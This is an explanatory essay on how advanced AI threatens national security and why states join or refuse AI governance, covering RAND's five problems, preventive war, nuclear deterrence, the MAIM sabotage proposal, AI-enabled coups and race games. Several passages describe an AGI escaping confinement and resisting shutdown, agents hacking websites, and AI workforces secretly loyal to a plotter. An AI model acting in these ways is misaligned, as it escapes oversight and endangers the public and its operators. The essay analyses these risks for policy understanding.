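# National security risks from advanced AI, and why states take part in governing it

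## What counts as a security risk, and what counts as a motive

National security means the protection of a state, its people and its institutions from serious harm. Traditionally, that harm came from foreign armies, spies and terrorists. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now also a concern because it may help attackers, upset the military balance between great powers, weaken a country from within, or take harmful actions that nobody ordered. Governments have responded with summits, laws and, recently, direct talks between the United States and China. They also expect AI to bring them wealth and power. People disagree about whether governments take part in governing AI out of fear, hope of gain, or both.

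### Frontier AI and how it spreads

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and answer scientific questions, whereas earlier systems mostly did one job each. Developers make these models by deep learning, in which they pass enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjust the connections between the units when the output is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

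Some writers include danger in the definition of a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) defines frontier models as those that are the largest yet in training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making them) and that may also pose several significant risks to national security. This definition assumes part of what the evidence has to establish, so capability alone is the safer criterion.

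Few states have companies that can build such models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States holds 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holds 15%, and companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These two countries are the frontier states. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the models they increasingly depend on.

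AI capabilities spread from their first developers to many users and states, a process called diffusion. Falling prices drive it, as do open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, put downloads of open models at hundreds of millions, across more than 150 countries. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The same downloads may worry a country's security service and appeal to its development ministry.

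Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software. Loss of control can happen without malicious intent, and experts disagree about where it begins. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two influential definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is much stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

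The definition of loss of control determines which incidents count as evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of their day could not yet cause a loss of control in the strict sense, but their evidence stopped at December 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) have since hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. An agent that breaks into a website before its developer shuts it down has not escaped permanently, but a government should not ignore it. A workable middle definition is that loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop.

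AI governance means the laws, agreements, institutions and channels that states use to limit, test or coordinate the development and use of AI. Examples include a domestic testing law and an incident channel, which is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI event.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that does much work on defence, drew up a convenient list of the dangers in February 2025. Mitre presented it to a cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate the following month, in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The list covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of one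 million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones.

Such a model might yield what he calls a wonder weapon, such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that it disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. Even if nobody used it, the weapon could unsettle the military balance in important regions and speed up the race.

Power could also shift more slowly, through many changes at once. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. AGI might alter the contest between forces that hide and forces that seek, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones. It might also change how much commanders should centralise decisions. The state that reorganised its forces best would gain, even if the breakthrough had happened in another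 country.

A third danger is that AI might act as a "malicious mentor", guiding people without expertise through each step of making a dangerous weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the tools otherwise available. Mitre grants that building a weapon of mass destruction takes much more than knowing how, though he expects AI agents to take over some of the practical tasks.

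AI systems might also become independent actors. Mitre describes an AGI that escapes its confinement, operates across computer networks and pursues aims its designers did not intend. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it an incentive to resist being turned off.

The last of the five is instability during the race to develop AGI, when perceptions may matter as much as the technology. A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage may build up its arms or attack early. Because that belief may be mistaken, the prospect of AGI could contribute to a war even if no one has built it.

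Mitre gave the senators hypothetical examples and no probabilities, so his list sorts the dangers without measuring them. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his views, includes his warning that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, keeping a powerful model secret to protect it from criminals may also hide it from a rival government, which may then assume the worst.

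*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a later paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shares military capability and loss of control with Mitre's list. The paper, which its introduction describes as "informed speculation", adds economic growth, influence over the world's information, and political effects. It also usefully qualifies the idea of a wonder weapon, since a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a cost that compared well with other methods, and might fail. Including growth matters for the question of motives because it makes prosperity one of the sources of national power.

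### Disorder inside a state

Most of the risks on RAND's list are external: rivals, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. The list covers only briefly the possibility that a state's own society or institutions could fail.

Public trust is one vulnerability. The United Nations panel warns that AI makes persuasive and misleading content easier to produce and target, and that this gradually weakens the shared understanding of reality on which social cohesion and democratic debate depend. Bengio and colleagues found that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing can, but they judged that AI manipulation outside the laboratory, though it does occur, is not yet widespread.

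AI's effect on jobs may also count as a security risk. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, predicted at the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI would cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies softened its effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reported. The early data that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had started to fall in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. CNAS advises the US government to cushion AI's effects on society, and includes this advice in its recommendations on rivalry with China. At least some security analysts, then, regard social cohesion as part of national strength.

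The people who control the state may also be a threat. The United Nations panel fears that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. If so, we need to ask whose security a government has in mind.

### Three kinds of motive

A state acts from a security motive when it takes part or refuses to take part in AI governance to reduce a danger to itself or its people. It acts from an economic motive when it does so for growth, market access, investment or technology. Regime security is a government's interest in staying in power, which can be very different from keeping the country safe.

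Economic motives can lead a state to join in governance or stay out. The incentive to join is often benefit sharing, which gives other states access to AI resources, systems or profits, sometimes on condition that they accept safety rules. States want this access partly for growth and development. Competition for capital can keep states out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of a regulatory race to the bottom, in which countries loosen their rules to attract AI investment.

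Technological self-determination is a common aim that is hard to classify as purely economic or purely security-related. Clare and colleagues describe states that seek it because they do not want to rely on foreign AI over which they have little influence. The motive is economic if a state wants its own industry, and it is security if the state fears that a supplier could use its dependence against it. Many governments presumably have both motives and cite whichever suits their audience.

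Less has been written about regime security. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI makes more sophisticated surveillance and social control possible, which appeals to states that rank stability and control above other values. This argument concerns why governments adopt AI, and applying it to why they take part in governing AI is an inference. Such a government might support international rules against AI-generated political content, oppose any limit on surveillance, and describe both positions as matters of national security.

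Security motives can favour speed as well as restraint. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) counts among American security interests limiting misuse, keeping systems reliable and controllable, and preserving a strategic advantage. The first two are reasons for caution, and the third is a reason for speed. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre urges the US government both to look for paths to a wonder weapon and to prepare for a loss of control.

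States may well race to build AGI despite the risks. Analysts at RAND built a mathematical model in which states weigh the perceived gain from reaching AGI first against the perceived risks, including misuse, war and uncontrolled systems. Their results suggest that the incentives still favour acceleration, although the analysts acknowledge that the model leaves out much of the real race. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

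A government's refusal to cooperate is poor evidence that it does not care about the dangers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reasons rivals might give for declining even joint safety work, such as the risk that it would advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive technology. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News connects this with his repeated warnings that such rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. His motive could be fear of Chinese power, a wish to protect American companies, or both.

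### Why motives are hard to see, and four tests

Trump's case is typical. Governments choose which reasons to give, and listeners know it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from an old problem in the study of war, that people cannot make private information believable just by stating it when others know they have a reason to misstate it. Even sincere statements contain a mix of reasons. The International AI Safety Report is about dangers, yet the British minister who wrote one of its forewords looked forward to prosperity and growth, and his Indian counterpart called for fair access to computing power and data.

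A state's actions can be just as ambiguous, because one measure may serve two ends. A technological advantage, for example, is useful in both war and trade. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep such an advantage, while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI).

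Motives do leave traces, though, and four features of state behaviour are open to observation.

| Test | Suggests a security motive | Suggests an economic motive | Suggests regime security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: what does engagement follow? | An incident, a worrying test result or a credible warning | A market opening or an offer of investment | Protest, or an approaching election or succession |
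| Cost: what does the state give up? | Sales, growth or freedom to develop AI | Little, or less than it receives | Openness and growth, in return for control |
| Membership: who joins? | The states most exposed to the danger | The states with a promise of funds, technology or trade | Governments that fear their own public |
| Content: what does the text contain? | Limits, tests and warnings | Investment and access | Control of information and freedom from outside scrutiny |

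Each of these can mislead. Timing can mislead because AI changes quickly and proof of harm arrives late, so a cautious government may have to act before it has much evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A new model may also raise the danger and the commercial stakes at the same time. Timing is most informative after an accident or attack that offers no commercial gain.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for security and technology, define costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. The harm can be political, reputational or monetary. A public pledge or a vote in an international body mainly risks a state's reputation. Licensing requirements and testing facilities have costs from the start, and verification (checking that the other parties to an agreement keep it) has continuing costs. Some spending, such as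 investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, may later pay for itself, which makes it weaker evidence of sacrifice. The companies that build AI may also bear costs that their government does not. Even a large cost does not show whether a state is practising restraint or racing, because a state gives up income for security both when it forgoes chip sales to slow a rival and when it slows its own laboratories.

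It is hard to tell why a state joined an agreement that offers rewards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to draw in states outside the frontier by sharing AI resources with them. One proposal is for an international organisation that would certify states' compliance with safety standards and require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Membership alone would not show whether a government had joined out of fear or to keep its market access. Absence is ambiguous too, since a state that cannot assess frontier models may not know how exposed it is. Membership is the clearest evidence of a state's motives when an agreement imposes obligations and offers no rewards.

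Anyone can apply the content test, provided there is a text to read. The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026 shows that the tests can give different results. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carries an account by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said the two sides would warn each other promptly of serious incidents, exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command. He did not present the dialogue as a deal about investment or market access, so its content suggests a security motive. The cost test gives much less support, because talks and warnings require neither state to give up income. Bessent also said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from their meeting contained the agreement.

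## Theories of how AI could destabilise states and the balance between them

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that foresee its likely result should usually prefer a settlement. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed an explanation for why governments sometimes fight anyway, called the commitment problem, which fits a race for AI well. A deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The other side may then start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to do worse later.

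### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

Suppose states A and B both want a piece of territory worth 1 per period. The dispute covers three periods, and A's AI advances after the first. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner keeps the territory for all remaining periods. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but falls to 0.2 after the advance.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole territory, worth 1. After the advance, A has no reason to give B more than B could expect from fighting, which is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to B, so B attacks.

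Both sides lose by going to war. A also expects 1.4 from it, whereas an equal split of the territory's total value would give each of them 1.5. B would even accept the whole territory now and slightly more than 0.4 later, and A would still do better than by fighting. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep its promise of that later share, and B knows this.

A smaller shift in power does not lead to war. If B's later chance of winning is 0.4, it can count on 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 after the advance. Peace can then be worth as much as 1.7, so B waits. B would do better to fight before the advance only if its later chance of winning were below 0.25.

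B also has more reason to wait if it doubts that the advance will succeed. If failure would leave B's chances at 0.5, it attacks only when it is more than about 83% sure of the advance's success. Heavy losses from war also favour waiting. If each side lost 0.6 by fighting, an attack now would bring B only 0.9, less than it could get from the first period of peace. The example therefore fits limited attacks with small losses much better than nuclear war, in which the losses would exceed the value of almost any prize.

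Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe a commitment problem of this kind. They argue that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, only for peaceful purposes. If Russia lost hope of disrupting American development or stealing the results, it might prefer a preventive war. The AI Frontiers commentary *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) describes a similar choice for China between permanent subordination and military action. Chinese leaders might calculate that a limited strike or a severe cyberattack on American data centres would not provoke full nuclear retaliation.

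Karl Mueller of RAND is more doubtful in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Mueller points out that an attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. China might not have the motive, because it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and try to make better use of it. Spying would be more useful for that than bombing.

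There is some historical evidence for both views. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He also observes that war between states is rare, especially over the past 80 years, although rivalry is common. States have used or considered nearly every method of preventive attack against nuclear programmes, from sabotage and assassination to air strikes, so there are precedents for limited attacks driven by fear. It is less certain that a government would become sure enough of a rival's coming advantage to act.

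### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that has it can make invasion ruinous for a much stronger enemy. Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND volume, gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States or China. If AI could remove this protection, it would change the balance between the great powers faster than economic growth could.

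An attacker might use AI to find the weapons its rival would retaliate with. Submarines survive because they are hard to detect in a large and noisy ocean, and mobile launchers survive because they move and hide. AI might locate both reliably by combining faint traces from sonar, satellites, radar and intercepted signals, a task known as sensor fusion. The attacker could also target the command network, so that the order to retaliate never reached the crews. Better missile defences could then stop whatever the victim still managed to launch.

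Fearon doubts that any of this would work reliably against a state that has prepared for it. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. If a state has 100 hidden weapons, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker also could not rehearse the real operation, so its estimate of success would rest on untested models.

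Hidden forces can also become harder to find. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that the sensor-fusion problem may be beyond any computer because information is missing and the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Cheap decoys make the problem harder. If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. Even a superintelligent opponent could not predict a route that a commander chose by tossing a coin in private.

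The command network is a more plausible target, because parts of it must use radio or other electronic links. States already keep much of it physically separate from outside networks, and they could do this more rigorously. Printed tables of random codes would protect some of the remaining messages. Fearon adds that disabling communications would disarm the victim only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

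A state's rivals would also adapt to its missile defences. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids such defences, partly because it worried about American missile defence. States could also make missiles whose paths change unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. These responses would preserve deterrence, though several would make the world more dangerous.

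Fearon makes a strong case that states could not depend on a disarming strike. His argument is weaker for states with small arsenals or little time to adapt, because it assumes that states have arranged their forces to survive an attack. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces and set off an expensive arms race. In a crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike, and a false belief could be enough to cause that fear. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a government might feel compelled to attack if it thought its deterrent was about to become useless. Peacetime tests cannot settle how leaders would behave, although simulated nuclear crises offer some indirect evidence.

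### What decides whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, AI could make smaller attacks more or less tempting. The effect depends on what the attacker has to accomplish, how many weak points the defender must cover, what each side spends, and which side adapts first. The balance between attack and defence is therefore likely to differ across forms of conflict.

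Fearon expects AI to help defenders in a war for territory, because attackers must cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. In recent wars, drones have helped both attackers and defenders. They helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces. Early adoption may matter more than any lasting advantage. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region before they had time to adjust.

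Cyber conflict is harder to judge. A tool that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, but defenders must repair every important system, while an attacker may need only one that is still vulnerable. Researchers have measured how well AI systems carry out some cyberattacks, but these measurements do not show how quickly hospitals or power companies would repair their software. Fearon also suggests that commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their networks will trust their own complicated plans less, and may be slower to start a war.

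The argument that AI favours attackers is stronger when a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause one. Someone who releases a dangerous pathogen does not have to defeat an army or hold territory, while defenders must detect the pathogen, design and manufacture a vaccine, and persuade people to take it. Fearon thinks it obvious that, if AI let anyone make such a pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

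Making an agent in quantity and delivering it are separate problems, however, and they may have held back earlier groups. Experts also disagree about whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen. Brundage worries that a model merely good enough for an attack may become widely available before societies have effective safeguards. Such early diffusion could be dangerous even if AI eventually helped defenders more.

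These differences affect which kind of governance a state should want. A government that mainly fears a rival's army has some reason to build better AI of its own. If it fears terrorists, it shares an interest with that rival in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Fearon compares this to how the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

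### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which starts from the logic of preventive attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The strategy's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate.

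Under MAIM, by contrast, the attack comes before the rival has finished its project. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop new weapons so fast that no other state could resist it. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage the project while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if every state expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance.

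Hendrycks and Khoja think that states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Leading projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A threatened government could climb an escalation ladder from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The strategy also includes agreeing on ways to inspect data centres and building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

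The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks that states would struggle to detect the AI development they were supposed to deter. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that counting chips and data centres can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised. A spy agency that watched only hardware could miss a similar advance, or mistake a large civilian computing project for a bid for dominance.

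The number of laboratories and the possibility of a sudden breakthrough make it harder to track a rival's progress. Arnold adds that spying to check this progress looks very much like spying to steal secrets. Given this uncertainty, each side might expect the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, and so decide to attack first. The earlier commentary on China is more optimistic about visibility, arguing that a superintelligence project would need enormous computing power and would attract well-known researchers. Brundage takes a middle position, writing that states can roughly estimate how much computing power a rival has, but that it is much harder to tell what the rival is using it for.

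Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but bad information is more dangerous when states' strategy is to attack based on what they observe. Their better argument is that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. That prediction is still untested, and fear might equally lead governments to hide their projects.

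Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line that a rival must not cross at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research. In their account of the debate, another critic, David Abecassis, objects that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could set earlier red lines if the margin proved too small.

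They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison is imperfect because vague threats deter best when both sides would recognise the forbidden act. An attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, but AI may take over a laboratory's research one task at a time, with no single event to mark the change.

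Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This answer supports sabotage as a way to delay a rival more than it supports the claim that the threat of sabotage would stop a state from trying.

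The risk of escalation depends partly on how much damage an attacker would need to do. Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI development as fragile, but Mueller thinks that the size and variety of the American industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Crippling it with bombs or missiles would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and the United States might then respond with conventional or even nuclear force. A small covert attack would be safer for the attacker but would probably achieve less. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter such an attack, because a state that is losing the race could gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for greater damage to the leader's.

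Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney also criticise the strategy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the pair doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, because American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a short lead into a very long one. The whole strategy therefore depends on a forecast about whether recursion would have this effect. If the leader's advantage stays small, its rivals have little reason to risk war over it, and in the example of states A and B, B would wait.

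### Speed, secrecy and accidental war

The contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume differ on when AGI might arrive, and this accounts for part of their disagreement about the danger.

| Contributor | Expected arrival of AGI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A long period in which rivals misjudge each other's progress | Faster and more visible development |
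| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Haste that leads to accidents, misuse or war | Common standards, inspections and incentives |
| James Fearon | His argument does not depend on a date | Terrorism and subversion by small groups | Secure nuclear forces, and perhaps joint limits on dangerous capabilities |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Leaders' beliefs about AGI, which could prompt a preventive attack | Resilient infrastructure, better detection of attackers, and dialogue |
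| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Military AI that looks the same as civilian AI | A "cartel" of states and companies with shared standards |

The sharpest dispute is over how fast to develop AGI. Kreps compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises. On this view, a shorter period of uncertainty would give states less time to miscalculate. Brundage expects haste to weaken safety and security. He cites the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which allows the company to relax safeguards if competitors do. He also notes that companies now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas they once held models back for months.

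Brundage has more direct evidence, but it concerns companies, and some of the faster testing may be due to experience. Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and reasonably transparent, but competition gives each side a reason to keep secrets. She acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it alone disclosed its progress.

Kreps also hopes AGI could help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Two of her fellow contributors doubt machines will be good at this. Fearon argues that outcomes such as war depend on too many small, hidden interactions, and Mueller points out there are too few past wars to learn from. A forecast that both governments trusted might still calm a crisis, but if it were wrong, it could mislead them both.

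Brundage and Mueller disagree about accidental war. Brundage imagines a "flash war", modelled on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that people cannot stop the fighting before it does serious harm. Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to start a war on its own in the near term and sets that possibility aside. He also considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not begin by accident. That evidence comes from wars that people chose to fight, so it is a weak guide to systems that could fire without waiting for a human decision. Governments can still prevent a flash war by refusing to let systems fire this way.

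Vaynman and Volpe share the others' doubts about traditional arms control. Inspectors cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and close inspection could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Their proposed cartel would require its members to mark military systems clearly, for example with distinct hardware. Unlike Hendrycks and Khoja, they expect the leading powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, so none could dominate for long.

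### How AI could weaken a state from within

The most familiar way AI could cause disorder within a state is by putting people out of work. Earlier machines usually took over particular tasks and left people free to move into more complicated ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what would happen if AI could do those too. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and most households depend on wages. If that share fell sharply and governments did not redistribute the gains, many people could become poorer even as the economy grew.

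So far there is evidence only for the first step in this chain, the weaker demand for early-career workers that Bengio and colleagues reported. A general collapse of wages remains a forecast, and unrest would depend on how quickly jobs disappeared and what governments did for the people who lost them. Historically, the threat of unrest has also given citizens some power over their rulers.

AI could reduce citizens' power over the state by making the state depend less on them. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged many governments to provide schools and extend political rights. If taxes came mainly from the profits of AI companies, a government would have less reason to keep citizens productive and content. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a government to a rentier state,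 which lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and can use it to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

Rentier states are evidence that a government's source of income can affect how it treats its people. The effect is not automatic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. The effect of AI revenue on a country may therefore depend on its existing institutions. An oil-rich ruler also still needs people to police the streets and collect information, and those people can refuse. AI may change this, which the comparison with oil leaves out.

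This dependence on human forces also hinders anyone who wants to seize power, because officers may refuse to join a coup and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could remove this obstacle. The leader of an AI project, a head of state or a military official might build an AI workforce that is loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person and can control robots and drones. The plotter would then need far fewer human accomplices.

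Winning the race to superintelligence could endanger a country's own constitution. The "Manhattan trap" commentary in AI Frontiers argues that a system strong enough to defeat every foreign army would also be stronger than the police, the courts and the armed forces at home. Whoever controlled it could ignore Congress, and a secret emergency project would leave the public little chance to object. This argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. People who want to win the race for that reason make the same assumption, so they cannot easily dismiss the danger at home.

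The theory that AI could make coups easier assumes that plotters now depend on soldiers and officials, and many coups have failed because these people refused to cooperate. Machines have not replaced enough of them for a coup to succeed despite their refusal. Repression through AI surveillance may come sooner, since a government can use AI to find organisers and prevent a protest while human police still make the arrests.

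Fearon is more worried about a state that can no longer act effectively. Individuals and small groups could use AI to spread distrust, adding to a trend that social media had already begun. He expects more division and scepticism, and thinks it fanciful that anyone could use AI to make most of a population believe one thing. Division and scepticism could leave a government unable to organise a response to the other dangers, including those from AI.

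Job loss and distrust could make a government too weak to keep order, while automated police and new sources of revenue could leave citizens unable to restrain it. A ruler who feared disorder might acquire surveillance and automated forces to protect the regime, and these would make abuse easier.

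## Theories of when a self-interested state accepts limits

A government may believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to limit its own systems, because its safety also depends on what its rivals do. Game theory is a way to work out when such a government would accept limits, even if it has no goodwill towards its rivals.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of the security dilemma in 1978. Two governments that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for. Jervis expected the dilemma to be worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI often meets the second condition. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can be used for attack or defence.

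Whether two self-interested states can make an agreement depends partly on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both do better if both keep it than if both break it. In an assurance game, each state prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, and breaks it only if it fears the other will. Jervis illustrated the assurance game with a story from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects the others will leave may go after a hare instead.

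States in a prisoner's dilemma need a reward for keeping their word or a penalty for breaking it. In an assurance game, they mainly need good evidence about what the other side is doing.

### A race that could end in disaster

Suppose two states can race to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if only one races, it wins. If both limit themselves, each gets 4. If either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 30. One state's expected payoffs are as follows.

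| | Its rival limits itself | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It limits itself | 4 | −30p |
| It races | 10 − 30p | 5 − 30p |

If its rival is racing, a state always does better by racing too, because holding back would give up an even chance of winning without removing the risk of disaster. The remaining question is what the state does when it expects its rival to hold back.

If p is below 1/30, or about 3%, a mutual race gives each state 5 − 30p, which is more than the 4 it gets from mutual limits, so neither state would want an agreement. If p is between 1/30 and 0.2, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.1, for example, each state gets 4 from mutual limits and only 2 from a mutual race, but a state that cheats while its rival holds back can expect 7.

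When p is above 0.2, a state no longer gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, and the game becomes an assurance game. At p = 0.3, such cheating brings an expected gain of only 1. But the states may still race, because at that value each expects to lose 4 if both race and 9 if it stops alone. A state would hold back only if it were more than 62.5% sure that its rival would do the same. At p = 0.5, it would need to be only about 36% sure.

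Rewards can help with both problems. If each state receives an extra benefit of 3 only when both limit themselves, mutual limits are worth 7 to each, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once p is above 0.1. At p = 0.3, the confidence a state needs falls to about 45%.

Fear of the rival has the opposite effect, and here the security motive for racing works against the one for restraint. Suppose the loser of the race expects to lose 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate it. Cheating on a trustworthy partner is no more tempting than before, so the threshold stays at 0.2. But being left behind is now worse, so at p = 0.3 a state must be about 71% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

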